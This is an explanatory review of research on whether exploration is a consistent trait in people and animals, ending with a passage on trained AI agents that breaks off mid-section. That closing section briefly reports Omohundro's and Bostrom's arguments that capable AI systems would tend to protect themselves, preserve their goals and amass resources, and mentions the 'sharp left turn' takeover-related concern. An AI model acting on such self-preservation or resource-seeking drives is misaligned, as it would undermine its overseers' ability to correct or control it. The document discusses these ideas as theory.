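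Finally, patients would have to repeat the tasks on another day, because their scores can depend on how they feel at the time. In Li and colleagues' study, making it harder to breathe during the task changed patients' directed exploration. Retesting also measures reliability, which affects how many people a study needs. Suppose patients and healthy people truly differ by half a standard deviation in directed exploration. A study with a perfect measure would need about 63 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If the measure's reliability were 0.30, as Witte and colleagues found for the horizon task, the observed difference would shrink to 0.27 standard deviations and the study would need about 209 people in each group. Li and colleagues had about 60 in each group, and Waltz and colleagues had 33 healthy people.

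## Whether individual animals explore consistently across tests

Unlike psychologists, biologists can breed the most exploratory animals with each other for several generations, have foster parents raise the young, and check which other behaviours change. They use the term animal personality for differences between individuals of a species that last over time and appear in different situations. Exploration is one of the main traits they study, along with boldness, activity, aggressiveness and sociability.

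### What the standard tests measure

Researchers commonly use three tests. In the open-field or novel-environment test, an animal enters an unfamiliar room, tent or box, and researchers record how much it moves or how many places it visits. In the novel-object test, they place something unfamiliar, such as a toy, near the animal and time how long the animal takes to approach. In the novel-food test, they time how long the animal takes to eat unfamiliar food.

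None of these tests poses the same trade-off as a bandit task. An animal in an unfamiliar room usually has no known reward to give up, so its behaviour doesn't show how much reward it would sacrifice for information.

The tests can also pick up fear and general activity as well as exploration. An animal that stays still may be frightened, and one that moves about may be looking for a way out or may be more active than others. Vernouillet and Kelly (2020), in *Individual exploratory responses are not repeatable across time or context*, note that the number of movements in a new room may reflect general activity as well as exploration, and that the delay before approaching something may also reflect fear of novelty.

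Small changes in procedure can alter what a test measures. Dusang, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial neophobia is still not correlated with object neophobia*, point out that if there is no food near a new object, an animal's only reason to approach is interest in it. If the object is next to food, a hungry animal has a reason to approach even if it dislikes novelty, so a long delay mainly indicates fear. Similarly, an animal placed in an unfamiliar room may try to escape, while one that can choose whether to enter may go in to explore.

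A test that suits one species may not suit another. Kees van Oers, a biologist who studies great tits, told the Dutch university magazine Resource in *Reading the mind of the great tit* (2019) that the open-field test would reveal no personality differences in pied flycatchers. Great tits move around to find food, whereas flycatchers sit still and watch for prey.

### Breeding great tits for exploration

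The case for a general trait is strongest in great tits. In 1993, biologists in the Netherlands collected wild nestlings, raised them by hand and tested them in a room with five artificial trees. A bird scored 10 if it visited four trees within a minute and 0 if it had not done so after ten minutes. The researchers also put two unfamiliar objects, a battery and a Pink Panther toy, in each bird's cage. *Epigenetics of Animal Personality* reports that each object was worth up to 5 points, with the maximum for pecking it, so the combined score ran from 0 to 20.

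The team bred high-scoring great tits with each other and low-scoring ones with each other. Over four generations, the average score rose from 6.45 to 15.00 in the fast line and fell to 2.31 in the slow line. Realized heritability measures how strongly a trait responds to such breeding. It is the change in the offspring's average score divided by the difference between the chosen parents' average and their generation's average. If the parents score 4 points above their generation's average and their offspring score 2 points above it, realized heritability is 50%. *Realized heritability of personalities in the great tit (Parus major)* (2003) reports 54% for these birds.

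Upbringing doesn't seem to explain the result. The team moved eggs to foster nests and mixed chicks from the two lines. The chicks' scores depended on their biological parents, and the foster parents had no detectable effect. But heritability was lower, at 0.25 to 0.33 depending on the calculation, when the team compared wild parents with their hand-reared young.

The total score combines two kinds of test, so a change in the total doesn't show that both parts changed. Van Oers (2003) provides more direct evidence in *On the Genetics of Avian Personalities*. A second breeding experiment selected birds for risk-taking (how they reacted to a possible threat), and van Oers estimated genetic correlations between the behaviours. A genetic correlation measures how closely the inherited influences on two behaviours are associated. It was close to 1 between risk-taking and interest in new objects,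 and somewhat lower but still high between risk-taking and exploration of the room.

The correlations between the birds' observed behaviours were only 0.17 to 0.45, but this doesn't contradict the genetic results. If only inherited influences connect two behaviours, then

observed correlation = genetic correlation × √(heritability of behaviour 1 × heritability of behaviour 2)

The breeding experiments gave heritabilities of 0.54 for exploration and 0.19 for risk-taking. Even if the genetic correlation between the two traits were 1, the observed correlation would therefore be only about 0.32.

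Genes could thus produce a strong general tendency even if the results of two tests correlate only modestly. The rest of the variation may include measurement error, but it also includes real effects of experience, such as learning, which can make a bird bold in one situation and cautious in another. The genetic correlations are imprecise because the breeding lines started from few birds. Van Oers acknowledges that some of the link could reflect separate genes that tended to be inherited together.

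It is also unclear whether the shared trait is exploration. According to *Endocrine mechanisms, behavioral phenotypes and plasticity*, great tits that explore quickly more readily approach new objects and take risks, and exploration speed is related to aggression and dominance. *The Female Perspective of Personality in a Wild Songbird* likewise links exploration to aggressiveness in females. A general lack of caution could explain these links at least as well as a desire for information.

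Great tits do explore consistently when the same test takes place under different conditions. In *Adaptive individual variation in phenological responses to perceived predation levels*, researchers made birds perceive either a low or a high risk from predators. Lasting differences between birds in exploration had a correlation of 0.93 across the two conditions, after the analysis separated them from variation within each bird. This is much higher than the correlations between different tests, but not directly comparable with them. Single scores would have correlated at only about 0.50, because each bird's exploration varied from one occasion to the next even under the same conditions.

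Age seems to affect consistency more than predators do. *Exploratory behavior undergoes genotype–age interactions in a wild bird* reports that the heritability of exploration in great tits falls rapidly during their first year, and that the genetic correlation between exploration at different ages is low. It also cites a review of many species in which animals' rankings on a behaviour correlated at only about 0.3 between life stages.

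### Genes for exploring and foraging

Hills and colleagues' theory is that a single search process evolved from foraging, with dopamine playing a central role. A link between dopamine genes and exploration in animals would fit this theory. *Drd4 gene polymorphisms are associated with personality variation in a passerine bird* reports that variants of a dopamine receptor gene in great tits are associated with the combined score for the room and the objects. Peter Korsten and colleagues later looked for this association in four wild populations and found it in only one.

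Some genes in flies and worms affect foraging behavior that more closely resembles the trade-off in patch-leaving tasks. Marla Sokolowski and colleagues found that fruit fly larvae with the "rover" variant of a gene called *foraging* travel further while feeding than those with the "sitter" variant. The two types travel similar distances when there is no food, so the difference isn't just in how active they are. In the nematode worm *C. elegans*, Andres Bendesky and colleagues found that natural variants of the gene *tyra-3* affect how readily worms leave a patch of food.

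These findings show that inherited differences can affect when an animal leaves food, but they don't show that an animal that leaves early will also be quick to investigate a new object.

### Repeating the same test

Biologists usually measure consistency by repeatability, the share of variation in a behaviour that is due to lasting differences between individuals:

repeatability = variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + variance within individuals)

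If the variance between birds is 4 and the variance between occasions for the same bird is 6, repeatability is 4/(4 + 6) = 0.4. Two rounds of the test should have roughly this correlation, so repeatability can be compared with the retest correlations in human studies.

A meta-analysis by Bell and colleagues found an average repeatability of 0.37 across many behaviours (cited in *Repeatability and consistency of individual behaviour*). It put exploration at about 0.5 and activity at about 0.25, according to *The role of individual behavioral traits on fishway passage attempt behavior*. Exploration in animals is therefore about as consistent on average as the behavioural scores in Anvari and colleagues' human study, which had an average retest correlation of 0.54.

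Estimates of the repeatability of exploration vary between species. *The Female Perspective of Personality in a Wild Songbird* reports 0.40 in great tits, and *Behaviour in captivity predicts some aspects of natural behaviour, but not others* reports 0.29 in wild crickets.

Measured consistency also depends on the time between tests. In *Personality in juvenile Atlantic cod ecotypes and implications for fisheries management*, the distance that young cod swam in an open field had repeatabilities of 0.80 and 0.56 over short intervals, but 0.48 and 0.36 over longer ones. *Personality over ontogeny in zebra finches* notes that most studies measure each animal only twice, often within a short period, so typical repeatabilities may overstate how long differences between animals last.

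Animals could behave very consistently each time they repeat a test and still have a separate tendency for each test. The zebra finches' traits were repeatable over the long term, but the correlations between traits were unstable.

### Four food-storing birds

Vernouillet and Kelly looked for consistency over time and between tests in four species of corvid, the family that includes crows and jays. They tested 12 pinyon jays, 12 Clark's nutcrackers, 7 California scrub jays and 7 black-billed magpies in an unfamiliar room with artificial trees. Six to eight months later, 33 of these birds did a second test in a different room. The jays and nutcrackers also had four novel-object trials, with a cup, a poker chip, a bottle and a plastic duck.

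The researchers correlated the most repeatable measures from the two tests. The correlations were 0.25 and 0.03 in the pinyon jays and 0.04 and −0.27 in the nutcrackers, and none was statistically significant. But a study with 12 birds has only about a 40% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, so these results can't rule out a substantial link.

The paper's title and abstract also overstate the lack of consistency over time. The delay before a bird visited its first tree had a repeatability of 0.73 in pinyon jays, 0.59 in scrub jays and 0.90 in magpies. All three estimates were statistically significant but imprecise. Other measures were not repeatable, possibly because the birds remembered the first room. The pinyon jays made 24 movements on average in the first trial but only 5 in the second.

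Different measures from a single test didn't always agree either. Nutcrackers that took longer to leave the start box in the novel-object test tended to approach the object sooner once they were out (correlation −0.36). The same bird could look reluctant or eager to explore, depending on which delay the researchers used to measure exploration.

### House sparrows in new spaces and with new objects

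Dusang and colleagues used food in both of their tests to make them more comparable. Their group had earlier found no correlation between house sparrows' responses to new objects and their willingness to enter a new space. That space had contained no food, so the researchers suspected that they had compared fear of objects with interest in new places.

The new study tested 26 wild-caught sparrows after a night without food. In the space test, a gap opened into an adjoining cage that held the bird's food. In the object test, the food stayed in the home cage with something unfamiliar on or near it, such as a Lego arch or a chain of paper clips. Each bird did two space trials and three object trials, in different weeks.

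Individual animals differed consistently in both tests. The delay before feeding had a repeatability of 0.67 in new spaces and 0.62 with new objects. But no correlation between the two tests was significant, and Dusang and colleagues conclude that the tests measure different traits.

The study provides good evidence against a single trait that fully determines both responses, but it could easily have missed a moderate link. The six correlations between delays in one test and delays in the other ranged from 0.17 to 0.33, all in the direction a shared trait would produce. They are not independent, because the delays within each test were strongly related. The highest correlation has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.64, and it rises to about 0.4 when corrected for measurement error using the average of each bird's trials.

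Dusang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have been too small. They cite meta-analyses that found mostly small correlations between different animal behaviours. If a typical correlation were 0.2, a study would need about 194 animals for an 80% chance of detecting it. Earlier research on the same two kinds of test is divided, with four cited studies finding positive correlations and four, including the group's own, finding none.

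The space test may not have measured the same thing in every sparrow. Some went straight to the food, so their delay probably reflected hunger and fear. Others entered the new cage but never ate. They may have been exploring instead of eating, which would resemble giving up reward to explore in a bandit task, but they may equally have been trying to escape.

### Mink and Darwin's finches

Noer, Needham and colleagues (*Context Matters*, 2015) tested 47 farmed American mink in their home cages with four new things: a dog toy, a toy car that made a sudden noise, a mirror and an unfamiliar male mink in an adjoining cage. They combined the delays at different stages of approach into shyness scores, which measure hesitation and so are only indirectly about exploration.

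Shyness was moderately consistent between similar tests. The correlations were 0.35 and 0.33 for matching scores in the two object tests, and 0.41 between the mirror test and the unfamiliar-mink test. Only one of the eight correlations between an object test and a social test was significant, but at 0.43 it was the largest of all. Its p-value was 0.003, so it is unlikely to be due to chance even after allowing for eight comparisons.

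Noer and colleagues suggest that the mink had at least two kinds of shyness, because each object test produced two uncorrelated scores. But their statistical method makes the scores from a test uncorrelated by design, so the lack of correlation is not independent evidence for separate traits. Each mink also did each test only once, so the reliability of the scores is unknown.

Darwin's finches in the Galápagos showed a much higher correlation, 0.6, between two measures of exploration. García-Loor, Gallego-Abenza and colleagues (2024), in *Aggressive behavior as a predictor of home range size*, counted how many parts of an unfamiliar cage each bird visited in five minutes. They then timed how long birds in the wild took to come within 10 metres of a metal grid or a coloured bag.

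This correlation is based on only 15 birds from two species, and its confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.85. It was 0.6 in the eight medium tree finches and 0.5 in the seven small ground finches, so mixing the species probably didn't create it. But neither of those correlations was significant, and the sample is too small to show how strong the overall correlation is. Coming within 10 metres of an object is also weak evidence of interest in it, since a bird might have been feeding nearby anyway.

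García-Loor and colleagues expected the more exploratory finches to range over larger areas. Instead, small ground finches that visited more places in the cage tended to use smaller areas in the wild (a correlation of −0.6). Medium tree finches showed no reliable relationship. Behaviour in a cage may therefore not reliably predict how widely a bird explores in the wild, although a finch that uses a small area might still explore it thoroughly. The study of crickets similarly found that behaviour in captivity predicted some natural behaviours but not others.

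Tadpoles and young frogs provide some further evidence of consistency between tests. *Behavioural consistency across metamorphosis in a neotropical poison frog* found one latent factor that linked how far the animals travelled in an open field with how often they crossed between covered and uncovered areas in another test. A separate factor described their willingness to leave shelter. The researchers called the first factor exploration, but both measures count movement, so it could equally be general activity.

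### When a test is too unreliable to agree with another

In some species, one of the tests has such low repeatability that it could hardly correlate with anything. *Extra-pair parentage and personality in a cooperatively breeding bird* (Edwards, Dugdale and colleagues, 2018) tested wild Seychelles warblers in a tent with three artificial trees. It added up each bird's hops, flights and trees visited in five minutes, then counted the same movements again with a pink toy on a branch. *Cognitive performance is linked to fitness in a wild primate* (Fichtel, Henke-von der Malsburg and Kappeler, 2023) measured how long wild mouse lemurs spent moving around an empty arena and how often they touched a toy there.

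The last column of the table shows the highest correlation we would expect between single scores on the two tests if one trait determined both and the errors were unrelated.

| Animals | Repeatability in a new space | Repeatability with a new object | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seychelles warblers, 2018 data | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Seychelles warblers, earlier analyses | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
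| Mouse lemurs | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| House sparrows | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

A near-zero correlation in the warblers or lemurs would therefore be almost no evidence against a general tendency to explore. In the sparrows, a single shared trait should have produced a clear correlation, so the weak one that Dusang and colleagues found is more informative, despite their small sample. Estimates of repeatability can also be uncertain, as the two for the warblers' object test (0.08 and 0.37) show.

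The two tests in each of these species also differ in other ways. *Repeatable and heritable behavioural variation in a wild cooperative breeder* puts the heritability of the warblers' behaviour at 0.17 in the unfamiliar tent but below 0.01 with the toy. Mouse lemurs that moved more in the arena were heavier, did worse on cognitive tests and lived longer. How often they touched the toy did not reliably predict any of these. Perhaps only the arena test measured a trait that matters to the animals' lives, or the toy test may have been too noisy to predict anything.

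### One word for several traits

Disagreement between tests is harder to interpret because researchers use trait names inconsistently. Psychologists call it a jingle fallacy to assume that two things are the same because they share a name, and a jangle fallacy to assume that they differ because their names do. Noer and colleagues cite work by Carter and colleagues, who found both problems in research on animal personality. In one of Carter's studies, wild baboons' responses to predators were unrelated to how quickly they approached new food, although researchers use both as measures of boldness.

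"Exploration" can also refer to different things, such as the number of trees a bird visits, the time a lemur spends moving or the distance a cod swims. A great tit that quickly visits four trees gets the maximum score for the room, while one that spends ten minutes inspecting a single tree gets zero, even though it may learn more about that tree. Studies of exploration may therefore disagree because they measured different things.

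The novel-object test has the opposite problem, because researchers give different names to similar reactions. Vernouillet and Kelly treat approaching a new object as exploration, Dusang and colleagues treat reluctance to feed near one as neophobia (fear of novelty), and Noer and colleagues call hesitation shyness. The cod study uses a fish's distance from the object as a measure of boldness, and Fichtel and colleagues call contact with it neophilia (attraction to novelty). Even within great tit research, the same reaction counts toward the exploration score in the breeding experiments and measures boldness elsewhere. A correlation between "exploration" and "boldness" may therefore mean only that two tests measured the same reaction under different names.

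Noer and colleagues propose treating a trait as an underlying disposition that researchers infer from several behaviours, much as psychologists infer a latent factor. Researchers would then not mistake a single delay for the trait itself. They would still have to decide what the disposition is, because a factor inferred from responses to a new room and a new object could represent curiosity, low fear or high activity.

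### Tests that make animals choose

Tasks in which animals can gain or lose food would be easier to compare with bandit tasks given to people. *Using repeatability of performance within and across contexts* tested grackles by repeatedly reversing which option was rewarded and recording how many trials each bird took to change its preference. The repeatability of this measure was 0.13 among nine birds, with a credible interval from about zero to 0.43. The task offers a real reward, but it measures flexibility. A bird may be slow to switch because it learns slowly or because it rarely tries the other option.

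A stricter test would give the same animals a patch-leaving task and a bandit task, and repeat both to measure reliability. If individuals that give up more food to investigate an alternative in one task also do so in the other, fear of a strange room or high activity would be a less likely explanation for the consistency. Rover and sitter flies would be useful for this because researchers already know they differ in foraging. If rovers also sampled uncertain options more often in a bandit task where exploring meant getting less food, the gene would be linked to two forms of exploration that standard personality tests don't measure.

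## Whether weak correlations count against a drive that everyone shares

A correlation between tasks measures whether the individuals who explore more in one task also explore more in another, so a weak correlation doesn't settle whether a whole species shares a drive to explore. Almost everyone gets thirsty, for example, but the people who drink the most at breakfast may not drink the most at dinner. A low correlation between the two meals wouldn't show that people lack a drive to drink.

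Three claims about exploration are easy to confuse:

- Individuals keep their rank. People who explore more than others in one task also do so in other tasks.
- Exploration is universal. Nearly everyone gives up some reward for information in every task where information could be useful.
- Exploration has a common mechanism. The same process produces it in every task.

Any of these can be true without the others. In Zid and colleagues' foraging model, everyone uses the same rule to decide when to leave, but a person's threshold for leaving can differ between tasks. People could therefore share a mechanism even if those who explore most in one task don't explore most in another. Everyone might also explore in every task but for different reasons, such as boredom in one and hope of a better payoff in another.

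### Where a shared drive would appear in the scores

Rast and Clayson (2026), in *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed‐effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement*, describe a standard way of splitting scores into parts. For exploration, a person's score on one task would be

score = overall average + person effect + task effect + person-by-task effect + error

The person effect is how much more than average someone explores in general, and the task effect is how much more everyone explores in a given task than on average. The person-by-task effect covers habits that someone shows only in that task. Suppose the scores are information bonuses with an overall average of 5 points. If a player generally explores 1 point more than average and the task adds 2 points for everyone, the player's expected bonus is 8. If the player's true bonus in that task is 5, the person-by-task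 effect is −3.

Only the person effect both varies between people and carries over to other tasks. If the variances are the same in every task, then

expected correlation = person variance / (person variance + person-by-task variance + error variance)

If the variance is 4 between people, 4 for the person-by-task interaction and 8 for error, the correlation between tasks is 0.25, and it would be 0.5 without the error. Differences between task averages don't affect the correlation because they shift everyone's scores equally. Rast and Clayson also give a coefficient for researchers who care about absolute levels, which counts those differences as error. But a drive that everyone shares would show up in the overall average, which appears in neither formula.

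The table describes three imaginary populations. The fifth column assumes that habits specific to a task last until the retest.

| Population | Average bonus | Standard deviation of true differences between people | Standard deviation of error | Retest correlation | Correlation between tasks | People with a positive true bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone explores equally | 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
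| Everyone explores, but with separate habits in each task | 9 | 3, unrelated between tasks | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 99.9% in any one task |
| Some people seek uncertainty and others avoid it | 0 | 5, the same in every task | 2 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 50% |

In the population where everyone explores equally, people's scores differ only because of error, so the correlation is zero even though the drive is universal. In the population of seekers and avoiders, the correlation is high because people's preferences last, but they share no drive to explore, since half of them would give up points to avoid an unfamiliar machine.

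Equal drives would be an extreme case of the reliability paradox, in which tasks with dependable average effects rank people poorly. Hedge and colleagues mention the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name the colour of a word that spells a different colour. In one large project, every attempt to replicate this effect succeeded, but those results don't show whether the same people are slowest each time.

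Real exploration scores look most like those of the population with separate habits. In Anvari and colleagues' study, the average retest correlation was 0.54 and most correlations between tasks were near zero. These results are consistent with a nearly universal drive, but also with no drive at all, because changing that population's average from 9 to 0 leaves both correlations the same. Weak correlations between tasks count only against a drive that is stronger in some people than in others across all tasks.

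### Average attitudes to uncertainty

To test whether exploration is universal, researchers need a score for which zero means that information makes no difference. They can use the weight on uncertainty for this, but not the switch rate.

Studies often find that people seek uncertainty on average, as Fan and colleagues found with their two-armed bandit. The data from Witte and colleagues allow a stricter test because the same people did three tasks. The table shows the average weight on uncertainty, with 95% intervals in brackets. The scales differ between tasks, so only the signs are comparable.

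| Score | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 0.10 (0.08 to 0.12) | 0.13 (0.11 to 0.15) |
| Restless bandit | −0.41 (−0.62 to −0.21) | −0.47 (−0.69 to −0.26) |
| Horizon task, long horizon minus short | 0.81 (0.48 to 1.14) | 1.18 (0.76 to 1.59) |
| Horizon task, long horizon alone | 0.32 (0.06 to 0.57) | −0.15 (−0.45 to 0.13) |

In both sessions, people preferred uncertain machines in the two-armed bandit and avoided them in the restless bandit. This is hard to reconcile with a universal drive, especially as seeking uncertainty would have earned them more in the restless bandit. However, they may have had little incentive to find the best strategy, which Witte and colleagues note usually earns only a few cents more in such tasks than a simple rule of thumb.

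The standard score in the horizon task measures how much more people prefer the less familiar machine at the long horizon than at the short one, so a positive score doesn't by itself show that people seek information. At the long horizon, people showed only a slight preference for the less familiar machine in the first session and no reliable preference in the second. Subtracting the standard score from these figures gives weights of roughly −0.5 and −1.3 at the short horizon. Witte and colleagues conclude that people avoided the unfamiliar machine when they had one choice left, and that a longer horizon mainly weakened this avoidance.

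### When habit looks like avoidance

The result for the restless bandit may depend on the model. Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, point out that people tend to repeat earlier choices regardless of the reward. Someone who does this keeps playing a machine they already know well, which can look like a dislike of uncertainty if the model has no term for habit. Witte and colleagues' model for the restless bandit had no such term.

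Tuzsus and colleagues reanalysed the choices of 31 men who had played a restless bandit for *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making*. The best-fitting model included both habit and an uncertainty bonus. The median bonus was 1.32 points for each point of uncertainty, and there was very strong evidence that bonuses were generally above zero. A man with the median bonus would give up about 5 points to try a machine with 8 points of uncertainty instead of one with 4.

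Witte and colleagues' figure of −0.41 is on a different scale, but dividing it by the average weight on value, 0.15, gives about −2.7 points for each point of uncertainty. The two studies therefore found opposite preferences in much the same task. Habit probably explains part of the difference, though the samples also differed. Fitting a model with habit to Witte and colleagues' data would show how much of the difference habit explains. Even with habit in the model, the 31 men's bonuses ranged from −2.01 to 5.40, so at least one of them still avoided uncertainty.

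Other shortcuts can have the opposite effect. Someone who leaves a machine after one bad payoff often ends up at a less familiar one, and so can seem to be looking for information.

### People who seek uncertainty and people who avoid it

*Multiple and subject-specific roles of uncertainty in reward-guided decision-making* used a model that allowed for both habit and reactions to the latest payoff. Fifty-six people chose between two options whose average payoffs jumped between three levels without warning. After every eight free choices, they had to make four set by the program, which weakened the usual link between value and uncertainty.

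On average, people avoided uncertainty slightly but to a statistically significant degree, with a mean weight of −0.073 on the difference in uncertainty. Individuals varied, and some sought uncertainty. If their weights followed a bell curve, the reported spread implies that about a third of people did so. People's weights correlated at 0.49 between sessions on different days, so error alone is unlikely to explain these differences.

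These people resemble the imaginary population of seekers and avoiders, although one task can't show whether they would have the same preferences in another. According to *Are There Reliable Qualitative Individual Difference in Cognition?*, if everyone shows an effect in the same direction, the explanation may be fairly simple, perhaps an automatic response with a biological basis. In a mixture like this one, where some people show the opposite effect, explanations that involve several processes or strategies become more attractive.

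The evidence for lasting preferences is limited. One reviewer of the study considered the sample small and wanted a replication, and another thought the paper was too quick to call the preferences stable. Relative uncertainty also had little influence on people's choices. Leaving it out of the model lowered the average probability the model assigned to people's actual choices by only 0.11 percentage points, compared with 7.28 points for expected reward and 5.72 for the tendency to repeat a choice.

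### People who do both

The same person can also approach uncertainty at one moment and avoid it at another. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, 194 people explored four virtual tables, each with two decks that contained different mixes of two colours. They had to learn which deck on each table had more of each colour. On every turn, they chose between two of the tables and drew a card from one. They earned nothing for the draws, but after an unpredictable number of turns they took a test that paid $0.25 for each correct answer.

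People usually chose the table they were more uncertain about, as estimated by a model of what an ideal observer would have learned from the same cards. But when their combined uncertainty about the two tables was very high, they chose the one they knew more about. If both tables were equally uncertain, the switch came when the ideal observer would be about 66% sure which deck was which on each table. Combined uncertainty was above this threshold on about 22% of turns.

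People tended to choose the table from which they had already drawn more cards. The study's simulations suggest that they kept returning to hard tables, which stayed uncertain even after many draws. A simpler measure, based only on the number of draws, would have made this look like a preference for the familiar.

The study proposes that people avoid uncertainty to save mental effort when they know little about either option. Those who approached uncertainty most at other times also tended to avoid it most when it was very high (r = 0.43), and people who approached it more did better on the test. This suggests that avoidance was not simply a mistake by poor learners. However, among people with the same tendency to approach uncertainty, those who avoided it more did worse. The study could not directly test whether avoidance saved time, because choices at high uncertainty were harder anyway.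 Instead, it showed that people decided faster when they followed a related habit of returning to the table they had last chosen.

This task gives a clearer view of information seeking than a bandit task, because people had no immediate reward to pursue. For the same reason, it doesn't show how much reward they would give up for information.

### Information that people cannot use

If people have a drive to explore for its own sake, they should want some information even when they can't act on it. *Inefficient prioritization of task-relevant attributes during instrumental information demand* (Rischall, Hunter and colleagues, 2023) summarises evidence that they do. That evidence suggests two motives: a wish to resolve uncertainty early and a wish to receive good news. The wish for good news can make people avoid information when bad news is likely.

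Rischall and colleagues tested 610 people with pairs of lotteries. Each lottery had two equally likely prizes, 120 points apart in one and 30 points apart in the other. People received the sum of one prize from each lottery but could reveal only one of the two prizes in advance. Revealing the prize from the wide lottery always left less uncertainty about the total, because the two remaining possible totals were then 30 points apart rather than 120.

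In one version of the task, people could not act on the information. They revealed the wide lottery's prize more than half the time, so uncertainty mattered to them. But they also favoured whichever lottery had the higher average prize, even though this did not help them predict the total.

In another version, people had to say whether the total was above or below 500 points, and they lost everything if they were wrong. Revealing the wide lottery's prize made the answer certain, while revealing the other prize left them with a 50% chance of being right. Many people still leaned towards revealing the lottery with the higher average, even though this made them more likely to lose everything.

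Only some people combined the two motives. The largest group responded to the average prize, and most of its members also revealed the wide lottery's prize more often than not. A separate group revealed the wide lottery's prize more than 90% of the time, regardless of the averages. A third group chose more or less at random and did poorly on the later decisions, so they were probably not paying attention.

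Participants had to reveal one of the prizes, so the experiment shows which information people prefer, but not that everyone wants information. In the version where the information was useless, revealing a prize also didn't reduce their reward, so their curiosity there doesn't imply that they were willing to give up reward.

### A shared drive, a flexible response or several motives

These results fit poorly with a constant appetite for information that nearly everyone has in every task. On average, people seek uncertainty in some tasks and avoid it in others, and individuals seem to differ in the same way within a task. Habit may explain some of the apparent avoidance, since the 31 men in Tuzsus and colleagues' reanalysis generally sought uncertainty once the model allowed for habit. But the 56 people whose payoffs jumped without warning still avoided uncertainty slightly on average, under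 a model that also allowed for habit. In the card task, people sometimes avoided uncertainty even though they had no immediate reward to protect.

A flexible response to circumstances explains more of the evidence. In the horizon task, people were more willing to try the unfamiliar machine when they had more choices left. In Witte and colleagues' two-armed bandit, they preferred uncertain machines early in a round and avoided them after five choices, when they had less time to benefit from what they learned. *Self-relevance dynamically biases exploration and exploitation in value-based decisions* found a slightly larger bonus for uncertainty when people played for gains than when they faced losses.

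But people don't always adapt to how useful information is. Exploring was pointless in Witte and colleagues' horizon task, yet people still responded to the longer horizon. They may follow a rule of thumb, such as exploring more when many choices remain. However, no single rule explains all the results. In the card task, overall uncertainty was usually highest early in a round, so people tended to avoid uncertainty at the stage when people in the two-armed bandit sought it.

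Several motives acting together could produce such reversals. *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty* found that adding a bonus for poorly known options made a model fit worse in a restless bandit with six options, whose payoffs jumped without warning. *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More* reanalysed the task and separated uncertainty due to lack of experience from uncertainty due to sudden changes. In the model that fitted much better, people avoided options they knew little about but were drawn to options that had probably just changed. The paper described these as a cautious motive and a curious one. A person with both motives would look cautious in a task where most of the uncertainty comes from lack of experience and curious in one where it comes from sudden changes.

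The preference for high prizes in Rischall and colleagues' study also suggests that several motives are at work, because neither a general wish to reduce uncertainty nor a sensible response to incentives explains it. But an account based on several motives can fit almost any result with the right mixture of caution, curiosity and hope for good news. It becomes informative only if researchers use the features of a new task to predict which motive will dominate.

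It remains plausible that most people share a weaker drive, valuing information more when they can still use it, even if they start from different levels and some dislike uncertainty. The horizon task supports this on average in both of Witte and colleagues' sessions, but the average doesn't show how many people changed. An increase of 0.81 could come from nearly everyone changing a little or from a minority changing a lot. To find out, researchers would have to separate true differences between people from error and estimate the share of people whose true increase is above zero.

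## What the findings imply for exploration in trained AI agents

An AI agent will usually do better at whatever it is trying to achieve if it knows more about its situation. One might therefore expect training on many different tasks to give agents a general habit of seeking information, because the habit helps in nearly all of them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro similarly argued that most highly capable systems would have reasons to protect themselves, preserve their goals and amass resources, whatever those goals were. He called these tendencies basic AI drives. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined this argument into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue certain goals because these help with almost any other.

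### From useful information to a general drive

Decision theory measures the value of information by how much it improves a decision:

value of information = expected result of the best choice with the information − expected result of the best choice without it

Suppose a familiar slot machine always pays 50 points, and a new one pays a fixed amount that is equally likely to be 40 or 56. With one play left, an agent that tries the new machine expects 48 points instead of 50 and can't use what it learns. With ten plays left, it can try the new machine once and then stay with the better of the two. It then expects 48 + 9 × 53 = 525 points, compared with 500 from the familiar machine alone.

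An agent that correctly calculates the value of information will explore when ten plays remain but not when only one does. It will gather information in most tasks without having a drive to do so, because it stops as soon as exploring would lose more reward than the information would gain. An agent with a general drive to explore would also give up reward for information it can't use.

Omohundro and Bostrom describe what capable agents have reason to do, so their argument mainly supports expecting agents that calculate whether information is worth gathering. To expect a general drive to explore, one also has to assume that training instils such a drive more easily than it teaches agents when information is worth gathering.

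### Two arguments from evolved minds

Evolution also shaped minds through many tasks, so the research on people might seem to show what varied training does. A sceptic about a general drive could argue as follows:

1. Human ancestors faced varied tasks in which information was useful.
2. If varied tasks produced a general drive to explore, people who explore more than others in one task would do so in other tasks too.
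3. How much people explore in one kind of task hardly predicts how much they explore in another.
4. Evolution therefore did not produce a general drive.
5. Training resembles evolution, so varied training won't produce one in AI agents.

Someone who expects a drive could use the same research to argue the opposite:

1. Human ancestors faced varied tasks in which information was useful.
2. If everyone has the same drive, it creates no differences between people, so correlations can't reveal it.
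3. People give up reward for information in some tasks, and many want information they can't use.
4. Evolution therefore probably did produce a general drive.
5. Training resembles evolution, so varied training will probably produce one in AI agents.

The sceptic's argument fails because everyone can share a drive to explore even if the people who explore most in one task are not those who explore most in another. The opposing argument is right that low correlations between tasks don't rule out such a drive, but it supports at most a weak one, because people on average seek uncertainty in some tasks and avoid it in others. Both arguments also depend on the assumption that training resembles evolution.

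### Whether evolution is a good guide to training

The same assumption is central to a dispute about AI capabilities. Some people expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in what AI systems can do, by analogy with human history. Evolution slowly built human brains, which then learned far faster than evolution could improve them. They think training might similarly create something inside an AI system that gains capabilities faster than training can add them.

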